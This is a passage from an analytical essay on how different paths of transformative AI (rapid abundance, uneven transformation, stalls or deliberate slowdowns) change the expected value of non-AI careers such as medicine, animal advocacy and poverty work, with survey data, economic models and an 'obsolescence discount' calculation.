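If the argument works, it changes which patients seem most urgent. Ordinarily, saving a five-year-old adds perhaps 65 years of life, and saving a 75-year-old adds perhaps ten. If rejuvenation arrived within those ten years, both patients could gain about 1,400 years. A heart specialist who treats old people in the 2030s might then do as much good per life saved as a doctor who vaccinates children. Making abundance more likely would also matter more, because everyone alive could gain the extra centuries.

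### Suffering relieved before abundance arrives

Relieving suffering now is still valuable, because neither later abundance nor later catastrophe can undo benefits people have already had. If a surgeon repairs a painful injury in 2028 that AI could have healed in 2036, the patient has still had eight years without the pain.

In Nardo's comparison, too, the cash might let a Kenyan family eat properly for a year, which would help them just as much whether or not superintelligence came later. The cash looks worse compared with saving the child's life only because saving the child has become more valuable. Hunger doesn't hurt any less at the time because a thousand good years will follow, so it seems hard to accept the further claim that one hungry year hardly matters in such a long life.

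Only this simpler argument applies to farmed animals. A chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks, so no such chicken alive today will see abundance. A campaigner who wins more space for chickens in 2028 would still improve the life of every flock until AI made the farms unnecessary. The argument is weaker for climate work, because much of the harm that work prevents would occur decades from now, when a well-aligned superintelligence might have prevented it anyway.

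## If AI transforms the world but old problems persist

AI could take over most work in the economy without ending poverty, factory farming or bad government. A fast-food chain might replace all its staff with robots and still buy eggs from farms that keep hens in cages, and a dictator might spend the new wealth on better surveillance. Many people who work on these problems expect a future like this, in which their careers would keep much of their value. Others doubt that it could last, or come about at all.

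### Dickens's case against a middle future

Dickens sees no plausible future in which transformative AI exists and factory farming persists. Such a future would be a middle ground between a slowdown in AI and a radically strange world. AI could slow down because it hits a natural limit or because people choose to stop developing it until they know how to make it safe. The strange world would have digital minds, machines that build objects molecule by molecule, and space probes that copy themselves.

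Dickens thinks that AIs working 100 times as fast as people could make about 500 years of technological progress in five. He quotes an analogy by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which someone lives through English history from 1520 to 2020 but feels only five years go by. Daily life hardly changes in the first year. In the fourth, railways arrive in January and the First World War breaks out in December. He argues that a society that could build self-copying probes could easily grow meat more cheaply than farmers can raise animals.

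He also argues that AGI would replace human labour and judgment in every field. Even if AI never surpassed a person in the top 1 per cent, companies could run any number of cheap copies, and he expects that unemployment would approach 100 per cent and that present political systems would probably collapse. Some economists take the premise just as seriously. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AGI can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, concludes that things would "go bananas" if computers could do everything people can, and admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years before really asking what would happen in that case.

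Dickens accepts that nobody knows how governments would change. But advocates who assume that AI will revolutionise technology while leaving the law unchanged are still making a prediction, and he thinks it is implausible. This seems right as a point about method, since someone who is too uncertain to forecast politics after AGI should also be uncertain about the technology.

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, which Dickens cites, Jan Kulveit similarly complains that economists usually assume secure property rights. A property right is often just a row in a database that a state is willing to enforce, so if AI changes who holds power, owners may lose their property. Kulveit adds that if an analysis relies on ten independent assumptions, each 60 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to any detailed forecast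 of a strange future.

### The dispute over cultivated meat

Dickens's main example is cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks called bioreactors. Many animal advocates hope that it will replace factory farming. Dickens was responding partly to *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, a March 2026 post about the obstacles that could remain. The post gives example probabilities for five steps, which its author stresses are not predictions:

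| Step | Example probability |
|---|---|
| AI solves the remaining science | 95% |
| Companies can produce the meat affordably at scale | 85% |
| Regulators work much faster | 50% |
| Political opposition eases | 40% |
| Consumers accept the meat | 70% |

If the steps are independent, the probability that all five happen is about 11 per cent. But a single upheaval could settle several of them at once, such as AI replacing both regulators and politicians. If the steps were as closely linked as possible, the combined probability would be 40 per cent, the lowest number in the table. A reader pointed out that countries might pass and repeal bans several times before settling on a policy, so one failure would not be final.

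Cultivated meat faces political obstacles today. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) reports that eight US states, with about 21.5 per cent of the country's population, have banned its sale. Italy and Hungary have banned it too, and as few as four member states can block a product's approval across the European Union if they contain more than 35 per cent of its people. In autumn 2026, Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) covered an appeals court's decision to uphold Florida's ban.

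Rethink Priorities expects AI to help a lot over the next five years with designing cells for cultivated meat and the liquid that feeds them, but probably not with overcoming bans on it. Conventional meat companies could use the same AI tools, and they have more data and money. However, the analysis assumes that AGI does not arrive within those five years, so it supports the claim that politics could delay cultivated meat before AGI, which Dickens could accept, but provides little evidence about what happens afterwards.

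How long the bans last may depend on who supports them. The March post attributes the bans mainly to agricultural lobbying. If that is right, AI might weaken them, because ranchers would have less money for lobbying once other countries were selling cheaper meat. But Mother Jones (2025) reported that the main American cattle association opposed the state bans, while Florida's governor presented his state's ban as a fight against the "global elite". Voters who see cultivated meat as an attack on their way of life might keep opposing it however cheap it became.

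People's tastes might also outlast their governments. Hazo, a reader replying to Dickens, argued that if AI is aligned, people after AGI will be mostly like people before it, and many will want meat that seems natural. In one American survey, 36 per cent of those unlikely to try cultivated meat said it wasn't natural. Great wealth might even prolong farming, since people who could easily afford a steak costing hundreds of dollars wouldn't need a cheap substitute. But in one experiment, people rated the taste of a burger made from ordinary meat more highly when they thought it was cultivated. None of this is strong evidence about what people will eat in 2040, because hardly anyone can buy cultivated meat yet.

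The March post concedes that most of its conclusions would fail if superintelligence came soon after AGI. Dickens expects this to happen unless people deliberately stop developing AI. Dickens and the post therefore disagree mainly about how long AI would stay near the level of the best human experts, and whether people would insist on making the final decisions in the meantime. Even a gap of a few years between the two would give campaigners time to improve the lives of many more chickens.

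### One event or many

Clatterbuck and her co-author at Rethink Priorities think the AI revolution may be many events, spread over time, with effects that differ from place to place, and they doubt it will be a single event. They cite Bertrand Russell's failed 1951 forecast of three possible futures as a warning against ignoring outcomes between the extremes. In a gradual, uneven transition, robots might run most American warehouses while a health ministry in a poor country still worked much as it does now.

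AI's abilities could be uneven too. A reader of Dickens's post suggested that AI might replace all programmers but never become good enough at investigative journalism or laboratory work. Dickens replied that this was virtually impossible, because programming and mathematics are the skills that speed up AI research, so an AI that had them would soon help to build one without the gaps. His reply is persuasive about gaps that more research can close, but less so about jobs that the law reserves for people or that customers want a person to do.

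Another reader, titotal, compared Dickens to someone in 1965 trying to imagine a world where immensely powerful computers fit in a pocket but nobody has travelled beyond the Moon. Technology can change enormously in one area and disappoint in another, for practical reasons that few people see coming. (Those computers couldn't do their own research, so the comparison may understate what AGI would change.)

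Clatterbuck and her co-author warn that opponents of reform can use AI too, and a long transition would give poultry companies and authoritarian governments time to do so. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways AGI could ruin a free society. It could give the state far more power to watch and control people, or it could make the state lose its authority to private groups that have AGI. Either outcome would be radically strange, and people would still be badly governed.

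Poverty might continue for a related reason. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour would entrench those who already hold power and weaken society's incentives to care about people. For example, a government that gets its revenue from automated factories needs healthy, educated workers less than one that taxes wages does. Kulveit's point about property suggests that today's owners may not end up with the factories, but whoever does control them might not share the proceeds.

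So Dickens's argument seems to give more reason to expect today's institutions to disappear than to expect today's problems to. But a career usually depends on both surviving. An economist might spend ten years learning how to improve a particular country's welfare payments. If AI then eliminated the ministry that makes the payments, the economist's expertise would be of little use, however many people were still poor.

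### Planning for two eras

Dickens recommends a short review by Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West for deciding which work could still matter. They spent a few days considering what advanced AI should mean for animal charities. They divide the future into a normal era, when the world is like today's with some foreseeable changes, and a transformed era, when AI has upended almost everything. The boundary may be blurred, and farming might be transformed sooner or later than medicine, but they think it helps to ask which era a project is meant to improve.

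They advise counting a project's effects in the transformed era as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to persist. Suppose that McDonald's promises to buy only cage-free eggs, and an advocate thinks it will keep the promise for ten years before AI transforms the economy. The advocate should then count only the suffering prevented in those ten years. (They also suggest a yearly discount, because nobody knows when the change will come.)

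Lewis Bollard, who has directed farm animal welfare grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, questioned this. He sketched six possible worlds in 2050. In three of them, McDonald's pledge was irrelevant because people were gone, food had changed completely, or nobody wanted McDonald's. The pledge still mattered in the other three, where the company survived a radical change, AI turned out to be more like the internet, or AGI never came. Bollard didn't see why the first three were obviously more likely. One reader put their combined probability at about 80 per cent or more, and assigned most of the rest to AGI never coming.

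West answered that companies already use a 40 per cent rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon such pledges, so a complete change in the world order would be an even better one. A company with no human staff might also soon find something more profitable than cages, which could be better or worse for the hens. Another reader replied that ten years is a short time for tastes to change, because most of the same people would still be alive.

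Some invented numbers show how much the disagreement matters. If a pledge keeps a million hens out of cages at any time and lasts ten years, it prevents 10 million hen-years in cages. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of lasting another 20 years, the expected total rises to 14 million, so counting the later years as zero would miss more than a quarter of the value. That is a substantial mistake, but the campaign would probably have been worth running for the first ten years alone.

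A pledge could also last without making any difference. In a very rich society, cage-free eggs might cost so little extra that cages would have disappeared without the pledge. The advocate's later effect would then be zero, even if McDonald's kept its promise forever.

### Lock-in and the laws that keep farms running

Vaintrob and West make an exception for lock-in. Normally a law lasts only as long as people support and enforce it, and new voters can elect politicians who repeal it. AI might remove this check. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of someone's values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years or more.

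For example, the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which can keep animal farming profitable when demand falls. If AI enforced a similar law permanently, farms might keep raising animals after people had stopped eating them. Vaintrob and West compare this to contracts under which dockworkers still receive pay after machines have taken over their jobs. A lawyer who got such a law repealed or given an expiry date might prevent an enormous amount of animal suffering.

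Without a law like this, they expect new technology to replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. They therefore advise people who want to help animals in the long run not to focus on farms. The animals that remain may be mostly wild ones that people keep for sentimental reasons, so an agreement about whether to take wildlife to other planets could matter more than any rule about cages.

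Other arrangements might also persist. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarises a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, who lists global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings among the possible causes of such persistence. MacAskill thinks several such mechanisms are fairly likely to be developed within our lifetimes, but he is not very confident that the events will occur.

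Lock-in can also preserve a well-meant mistake. A declaration on the rights of Mother Earth includes a right for all beings not to have their genetic structure modified in ways that threaten their integrity or healthy functioning. West worries that making this permanent might prevent people from breeding farmed animals that feel less pain. An advocate would therefore need to know both that a rule would last and that it would still be good in a very different world. Vaintrob and West think such opportunities are worth searching for, but they had hardly looked and knew of no concrete ones.

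### Huge stakes and tiny chances

Vaintrob and West reject the argument that the transformed era could contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them is worth more than any cage-free campaign. By that reasoning, it might be worth training today's AI models to oppose factory farming, even though later models may not inherit their values and there may be no farms left. Vaintrob and West think such a project could just as easily do harm without a concrete reason to expect a benefit.

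The reasoning is easier to test as a formula. Let p be the probability that a project causes a huge benefit, q the probability that it causes an equally huge harm, and V the size of either. Then

expected value = (p − q)V

Suppose V is 100 trillion animals and p is one in a million. If the project could do no harm, it would help 100 million animals in expectation, far more than a campaign certain to help one million. If harm is exactly as likely as benefit, the expected value is zero, however large V is.

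But the rejection works only if p and q are extremely close. If q were 99 per cent of p, the speculative project would still help a million animals in expectation, as many as the campaign. Saying that the project could go either way is therefore not enough to dismiss the argument, because one outcome might be slightly more likely than the other.

Vaintrob and West could reply that nobody knows whether the project is more likely to help or harm. Without evidence either way, it is as likely to be slightly harmful on balance as slightly helpful, and these possibilities cancel out. This seems correct, but when V is so large, even weak evidence would overturn this conclusion. A better, practical defence of their rule is that people cannot reliably detect a 1 per cent difference between two one-in-a-million chances, and those who like a project will tend to guess in its favour. Ignoring such guesses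 will sometimes mean missing a good project, but accepting them would let people claim that almost any career is the most important in the world.

However, a small chance is not always a guess. Dickens supposes that aligned superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of caring about animals by default, and says it could still be worth trying to raise that to 91. If a thousand people could do this together, each would contribute, on average, one chance in 100,000. Like one vote in an election, that is a tiny share of an effect with a possible mechanism behind it. Vaintrob and West are unsure the thousand people could do it, because companies may train later AIs by quite different methods, and competition between AIs may shape their behaviour more than their values do.

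*Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that people often regard preventing extinction as a unique case in which present actions can predictably affect the value of the very long-term future. This favours AI safety over most attempts to shape the transformed era, at least for those who expect the future to be good. Someone who thinks humanity would spread factory farming to other planets may be much less sure that preventing extinction makes the future better.

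### Work that could survive the change

Work has a better chance of mattering in the transformed era if its effects last, are predictably good there, and depend little on present institutions. The cage-free pledge would predictably do good as long as there are still hens in cages, but it depends on a company that may not exist. Land titles for poor farmers depend on a state that will enforce them. Repealing a permanent farm subsidy depends on the legal system only until the repeal is complete, and Vaintrob and West think parts of American law are unusually likely to survive.

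A child whose life a doctor saves may live into the transformed era. Her survival doesn't depend on a ministry or charity the way a welfare programme depends on one for continued funding. It is much harder to predict whether her later life will be good.

Knowledge also depends fairly little on institutions. Clatterbuck and her co-author point out that AI probably won't change whether chickens are sentient or what makes them suffer, though genetic engineering might. A biologist's findings could therefore remain true even if every farm law disappeared. But AGI might make the same discoveries within weeks, so the findings would matter most if they influenced a decision before then, such as what a company trains its AI to value or which animals a lasting treaty protects.

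This makes training time a serious problem for anyone choosing a career to influence lock-in. A student who starts a law degree in 2027 may qualify after the important rules have been written, whereas an experienced agricultural lawyer could start looking for dangerous subsidies now. Vaintrob and West favour building flexible capacity to help animals. For a student, that might mean learning to draft and negotiate rules in general before specialising in one country's farm laws.

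## If AI stalls, is held back or changes society slowly

In this future, hospitals in 2045 still employ doctors and nurses, most meat comes from animals, and governments get much of their money by taxing wages. People may use AI everywhere, as they now use computers, but someone from 2026 would recognise the world and most of its problems.

AI could stop improving, people could deliberately slow its development, or capable AI could take decades to change how hospitals, farms and governments work. Dickens expects either a slowdown or a radically strange world, which leaves little room for the third possibility, but many economists seem to expect it. How much a non-AI career would achieve depends on how long the delay lasts and what causes it.

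### Capable AI that spreads slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, not something like a separate species that acts on its own and might become superintelligent. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. The prediction matters most to someone choosing a career.

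Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion in slides for a World Bank conference. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Diffusion happens as people adopt the products and adapt their work to them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to lag decades behind the technology in areas where mistakes are dangerous, because there is a limit to how fast institutions and regulators can change.

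Medicine partly supports this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that AI systems that diagnose as accurately as doctors in research often take another three to five years to be widely used in hospitals. Regulators have to approve the systems, hospitals have to fit them into their routines, and doctors have to learn to use them. Coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years. Both delays are much shorter than decades.

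Many AI researchers have predicted a longer lag. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Taken literally, this means people would keep some jobs for 69 years after machines could do all of them better. The 2116 forecast is not very stable, since the previous survey put full automation in 2164, and changing a question's wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers expect a long gap than of how long the gap will be.

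Critics reply that AI is not a normal technology because it could replace the people who have to adopt it. A factory owner who bought electric motors in 1900 still needed engineers to rearrange the machines and managers to retrain the workers. AGI could do those jobs itself. An owner who refused to use it could lose customers to a competitor run entirely by AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long response to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence about how fast hospitals will change.

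The point about replacing adopters seems strongest where anyone can start a company, as in software. It is weaker where the law requires a person. A hospital without human doctors would need a licence, and a court without a human judge would need new legislation. Many people with non-AI careers work in areas like these. But slow institutions don't always slow the people they serve. A villager a day's walk from the nearest doctor might ask an AI for medical advice long before the health ministry has a policy on it.

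Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk is now about how quickly AGI would transform the world. Many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but think the transformation will take a long time. To expose the difference, Cotra suggests asking people to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop things like batteries, materials and robots. They would then estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make each year.

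Someone who answers two expects 20 years' worth of progress by 2038, and someone who answers 50 expects 500 years' worth. If the same speeds applied to medicine, a student who answered two could plan a fairly ordinary career in malaria research, but one who answered 50 could not, even though both expect AGI in the same year.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about the future of the American economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 academic economists, 52 AI company employees and AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

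The researchers described three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. The slow and rapid ones were much like those in the institute's survey about catastrophes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person five days. The scenarios covered only what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, so respondents had to judge how quickly people would start using it.

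On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance of being the best match for 2030, and the moderate one 47 per cent. But the median respondent in all five groups expected the economy to grow by only 2.5 per cent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run, so respondents expected a small boost.

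Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks, as in the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast growth of just 3.5 per cent by 2050. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 per cent to 55 per cent, with AI causing roughly half the fall. Some economists explained their forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to make workers much more productive. Others mentioned how long it takes to build power plants and data centres, or expected ageing populations and trade wars to offset some of the gains.

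Someone who thinks AGI would do nearly all work may find 3.5 per cent hard to believe, because companies would have a strong reason to build many robots if robots could do every factory job better than people. The economists' own 80 per cent interval for growth in this scenario was wide, from 1 to 7 per cent. The survey also closed before the summer of 2026, when AI began to advance "drastically faster", according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This might lead economists to give the rapid scenario a probability above 14 per cent, but it wouldn't by itself change the growth they expect in that scenario.

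Economists disagree most about that view. Karger and colleagues analysed the long-run forecasts and found that experts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive. So a student could be sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 and still not know whether to expect an ordinary working life.

### A model with much faster growth

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model that allows for much bigger changes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030 from assumptions about which tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

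In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economy then grows by 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The difference from the economists' forecasts is easier to see as the time an economy would take to double in size if each rate continued:

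| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast in all five groups | 2.5% | 28 |
| Economists' forecast for 2050 after rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 |
| Anthropic Institute's extreme case in 2030 | 15% | 5 |

The two studies are compatible. Karger and colleagues told people what AI could do and asked what would follow, whereas Korinek and colleagues assumed a level of AI use for each case and calculated the consequences. The cases have no probabilities attached, so the model shows how much the economy could change if companies handed over half of their cognitive work to AI within four years, but not whether companies would do so. It also leaves out financial crises, catastrophes and rapid progress in robotics.

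The difference matters a great deal for the hope that growth will end poverty. For an economy to become ten times as large, as in the earlier example about American aid, would take about 16 years at 15 per cent growth a year. At 3.5 per cent it would take about 67 years, longer than most people's careers.

We can't yet tell from economic data which path we are on. According to Korinek and colleagues, the muted effects on jobs so far are consistent with both a modest change and the very beginning of an extreme one. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. A graduate who waits for clearer evidence before committing to a long training could lose several years, but committing now because the 2026 figures show little disruption could mean training for a job that soon disappears.

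### Careers while AI spreads

Slow spread would probably also be uneven. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If this pattern continued, AI might transform a London law firm in the 2030s but a district hospital in Malawi not until the 2050s. Health work in poor countries would then keep its value longer than similar work in rich ones.

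Careers that need long training would keep much of the value they would lose if AGI changed everything quickly. A student who starts a six-year medical degree in 2027 would qualify in 2033 and could treat patients until the 2070s. People would still have to do the job, though it would change. A doctor might spend less time on diagnosis and more with patients who don't trust a machine's advice.

AI could also make non-AI work more effective without replacing the people who do it. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), Vaintrob and West consider a future in which AI is a huge deal, like the internet, but not utterly transformative. Animal advocates might have perhaps a lot of money and powerful new tools, such as AI that checks whether companies are keeping their promises about cages. The world might still be predictable enough to plan for, though Vaintrob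 and West warn that this future may be fairly unlikely, or may turn out too bizarre to plan for.

The speed of change could even alter whether a project is worth pursuing. Farmers can use sensors and AI to monitor their animals, which might help them notice illness but might also let them crowd more animals into a shed. Vaintrob and West are sceptical about campaigning against the harmful uses, partly because lobbying takes years and AI may transform farming first. If AI spreads slowly, that objection mostly no longer applies, and a law passed in 2032 could protect animals for decades. Slow change wouldn't resolve their other doubt, which is that they found no specific project that looked promising.

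### If AI stops improving

Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In these scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the OECD considers all four plausible. If progress stalls, AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but it makes mistakes and needs people to give it detailed instructions and check its work. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks but still cannot learn new skills reliably.

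Other technologies have advanced quickly and then slowed. Passenger aircraft speeds rose sharply between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after its golden age from the 1940s to the 1960s because researchers had already found the easiest ones. AI could stall similarly if larger training runs brought smaller gains, companies ran short of chips, investors withdrew, or nobody found a better method.

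The OECD's scenarios start from 2025, and AI progress has not appeared to stall so far in 2026. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. AI could still plateau, but it would do so at a higher level than the OECD described.

Society would still change if AI stalled. Airliners hardly got faster after 1960, but flying became cheap and changed how people lived. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, hospitals and companies could spend the next 20 years working out how to use what already existed. A biologist's career would still be fairly safe, because AI could suggest experiments but someone would have to run many of them and notice when the suggestions were wrong.

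A lasting stall in AI would most benefit careers whose work takes many years to produce results, because fast AI progress threatens nearly all of that work's value. A plant breeder might need 15 years to develop a drought-tolerant crop, and a climate scientist may be trying to prevent harm in the 2070s. These careers would gain much less from a stall that ended after five years.

### A stall that begins with a financial crash

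AI could stall if the money runs out. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to others.

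Slow adoption could cause AI development to stall. Companies borrow to build data centres and expect to repay their loans from AI's profits. If hospitals and businesses take ten years to adopt AI instead of three, those profits may arrive too late, and lenders might then refuse to fund the next generation of models. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, named late profits as one of the dangers, along with overvalued returns and a loss of public trust.

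The Bank was warning about financial stability and did not predict that AI progress would end. It also judged that the British financial system had been resilient. A crash might not stop AI for long. Many internet companies failed after share prices collapsed in 2000, but the internet kept spreading and within a few years had become more important.

### If people hold AI back

People could also slow AI down on purpose. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. They did not ask for a pause, but they argued that society might need the option of taking more time. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

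*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), goes further. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can help build its successors. Amodei still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In his September essay, he hoped slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", but expected progress to seem fast anyway.

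One of his proposals is that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about AI. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

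The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. Its scenario *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation and not a forecast, has the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains why the group thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Making the risk very small would take many years, and the United States is not nearly far enough ahead to slow down alone for that long and keep its lead.

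A delay of years matters much more to a non-AI career than a delay of months. Suppose that, without a delay, superintelligence would arrive at the start of 2030 and immediately make all non-AI work unnecessary. The table shows how long two people could work before it arrives: a nurse who takes up a post at the start of 2027, and a student who will qualify as a doctor at the start of 2033.

| Delay to superintelligence | Nurse's working years | New doctor's working years |
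|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| 126 days | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2 years | 5 | 0 |
| 10 years | 13 | 7 |
| 30 years | 33 | 27 |

So the delay Amodei hopes for would help the nurse but not the student. Even under the ten-year plan, the student would get only seven years of practice after six years of training.

However, a short delay could also be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. Amodei thinks that using an extra year or two this way could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the delay cut the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, a child whom the nurse vaccinated in 2028 would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe instead of 80. The expected value of the child's later life would rise by an eighth without the nurse doing anything differently.

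Political support for even a modest slowdown is uncertain. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A student counting on a delay of decades would need governments to agree to far more than Amodei has asked for.

### When the cause of the delay also damages other work

A world without transformative AI might not resemble the present world continued, because whatever stopped AI might also have stopped much else. Vaintrob and West give the example of someone who thinks that AI would probably stall only because of a large nuclear war. The same war might also end animal advocacy, so this person should not expect much from advocacy in the worlds where AI stalls.

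The medical researcher in the earlier example valued her work at 100 units in futures other than catastrophe and abundance, and those futures contributed 30 units to her total. She had assumed that nothing in them would disrupt her laboratory. But her work might be worth only 60 units after a financial crash and 10 after a nuclear war. If 15 per cent of those futures involve a crash and 5 per cent a war, their contribution falls slightly, to about 27 units. If 10 per cent involve a crash and 60 per cent a war, it falls to about 13.

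This creates a problem for people who are very confident about AI. If they think only a disaster could hold AI back, they should expect most futures where it is held back to be disastrous. They cannot justify a career by saying it would be useful if AI stalled without also asking whether it would be useful after the disaster. People who instead think AI could easily reach a technical limit, or that hospitals will be slow to adopt it, can expect a fairly peaceful delay.

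A crash would do less damage than a war, but it could still hurt many careers. The Bank of England notes that rising public debt has left governments less able to respond to future shocks, and a government short of money might cut foreign aid or research grants. A charity whose donors made their fortunes from AI shares could lose most of its income within weeks. More families would need help, so the work that survived might do more good. A nurse in a public hospital would probably keep her job, but a researcher on a three-year grant might be unable to fund the project, even though AI no longer threatened it.

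## If transformation comes only after the work has paid off

Work keeps its value in this future if its benefits arrive before AI transforms the world. A transformation in 2045 might leave hospitals, farms and charities unrecognisable, but it could not undo the good that people had already done.

Whether a career's benefits arrive before the transformation depends on the project as well as on AI. A nurse might help patients for years before the transformation, while a plant breeder might still be developing a new crop when it comes. Nobody knows the date, so anyone choosing between such careers has to estimate how likely each year's benefits are to arrive in time.

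### The obsolescence discount

An obsolescence discount is a yearly reduction in a project's expected benefits for the chance that AI has by then made them irrelevant. To apply it, take the benefit due in each year, multiply it by the probability that the transformation has not yet happened, and add up the results. If bₜ is the benefit due t years from now and Sₜ is that probability, then

expected value = b₀S₀ + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + …

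The simplest version assumes the same chance of transformation, r, every year, so Sₜ = (1 − r)ᵗ. At 10 per cent a year, about 35 per cent of the value due in 10 years survives, and about 12 per cent of the value due in 20.

The 10 per cent is only an illustration, though Vaintrob and West also use it as a simple model in their review for animal charities. Conrad (2026) argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that funders who see a 25 to 60 per cent chance of transformative AI within five years should already be changing their grants. Those figures equal a constant yearly chance of about 6 to 17 per cent.

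Suppose that someone could do equally useful work every year for 40 years, starting now. At 10 per cent a year, the career is worth

(1 − 0.9⁴⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 9.9 effective years.

If the same person trains for ten years and then works for 30, it is worth

0.9¹⁰ × (1 − 0.9³⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 3.3 effective years.

So the training takes up a quarter of the career but removes two thirds of its expected value. The training could still be worthwhile if it made the person much more useful afterwards. The last column of the table shows how many times as useful each working year would have to become.

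| Yearly chance of transformation | 40 years of work, starting now | 10 years of training, then 30 of work | Usefulness needed to justify the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 30 | 1.3 times |
| 2% | 27.7 | 18.6 | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 17.4 | 9.4 | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 9.9 | 3.3 | 3 times |
| 20% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 9.3 times |

A surgeon might well do three times as much good in a year as the same person could have done without training, but nine times as much is far less plausible. The calculation also slightly undervalues medicine, because junior doctors treat patients while they learn. If the last five years of training are half as useful as ordinary work, the total at 10 per cent rises from 3.3 to 4.5. A student with two years of training left, followed by 30 years of work, can expect 7.8. The discount is therefore a much stronger reason not to start a long training than to abandon one.

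### If the risk changes, or benefits outlast the transformation

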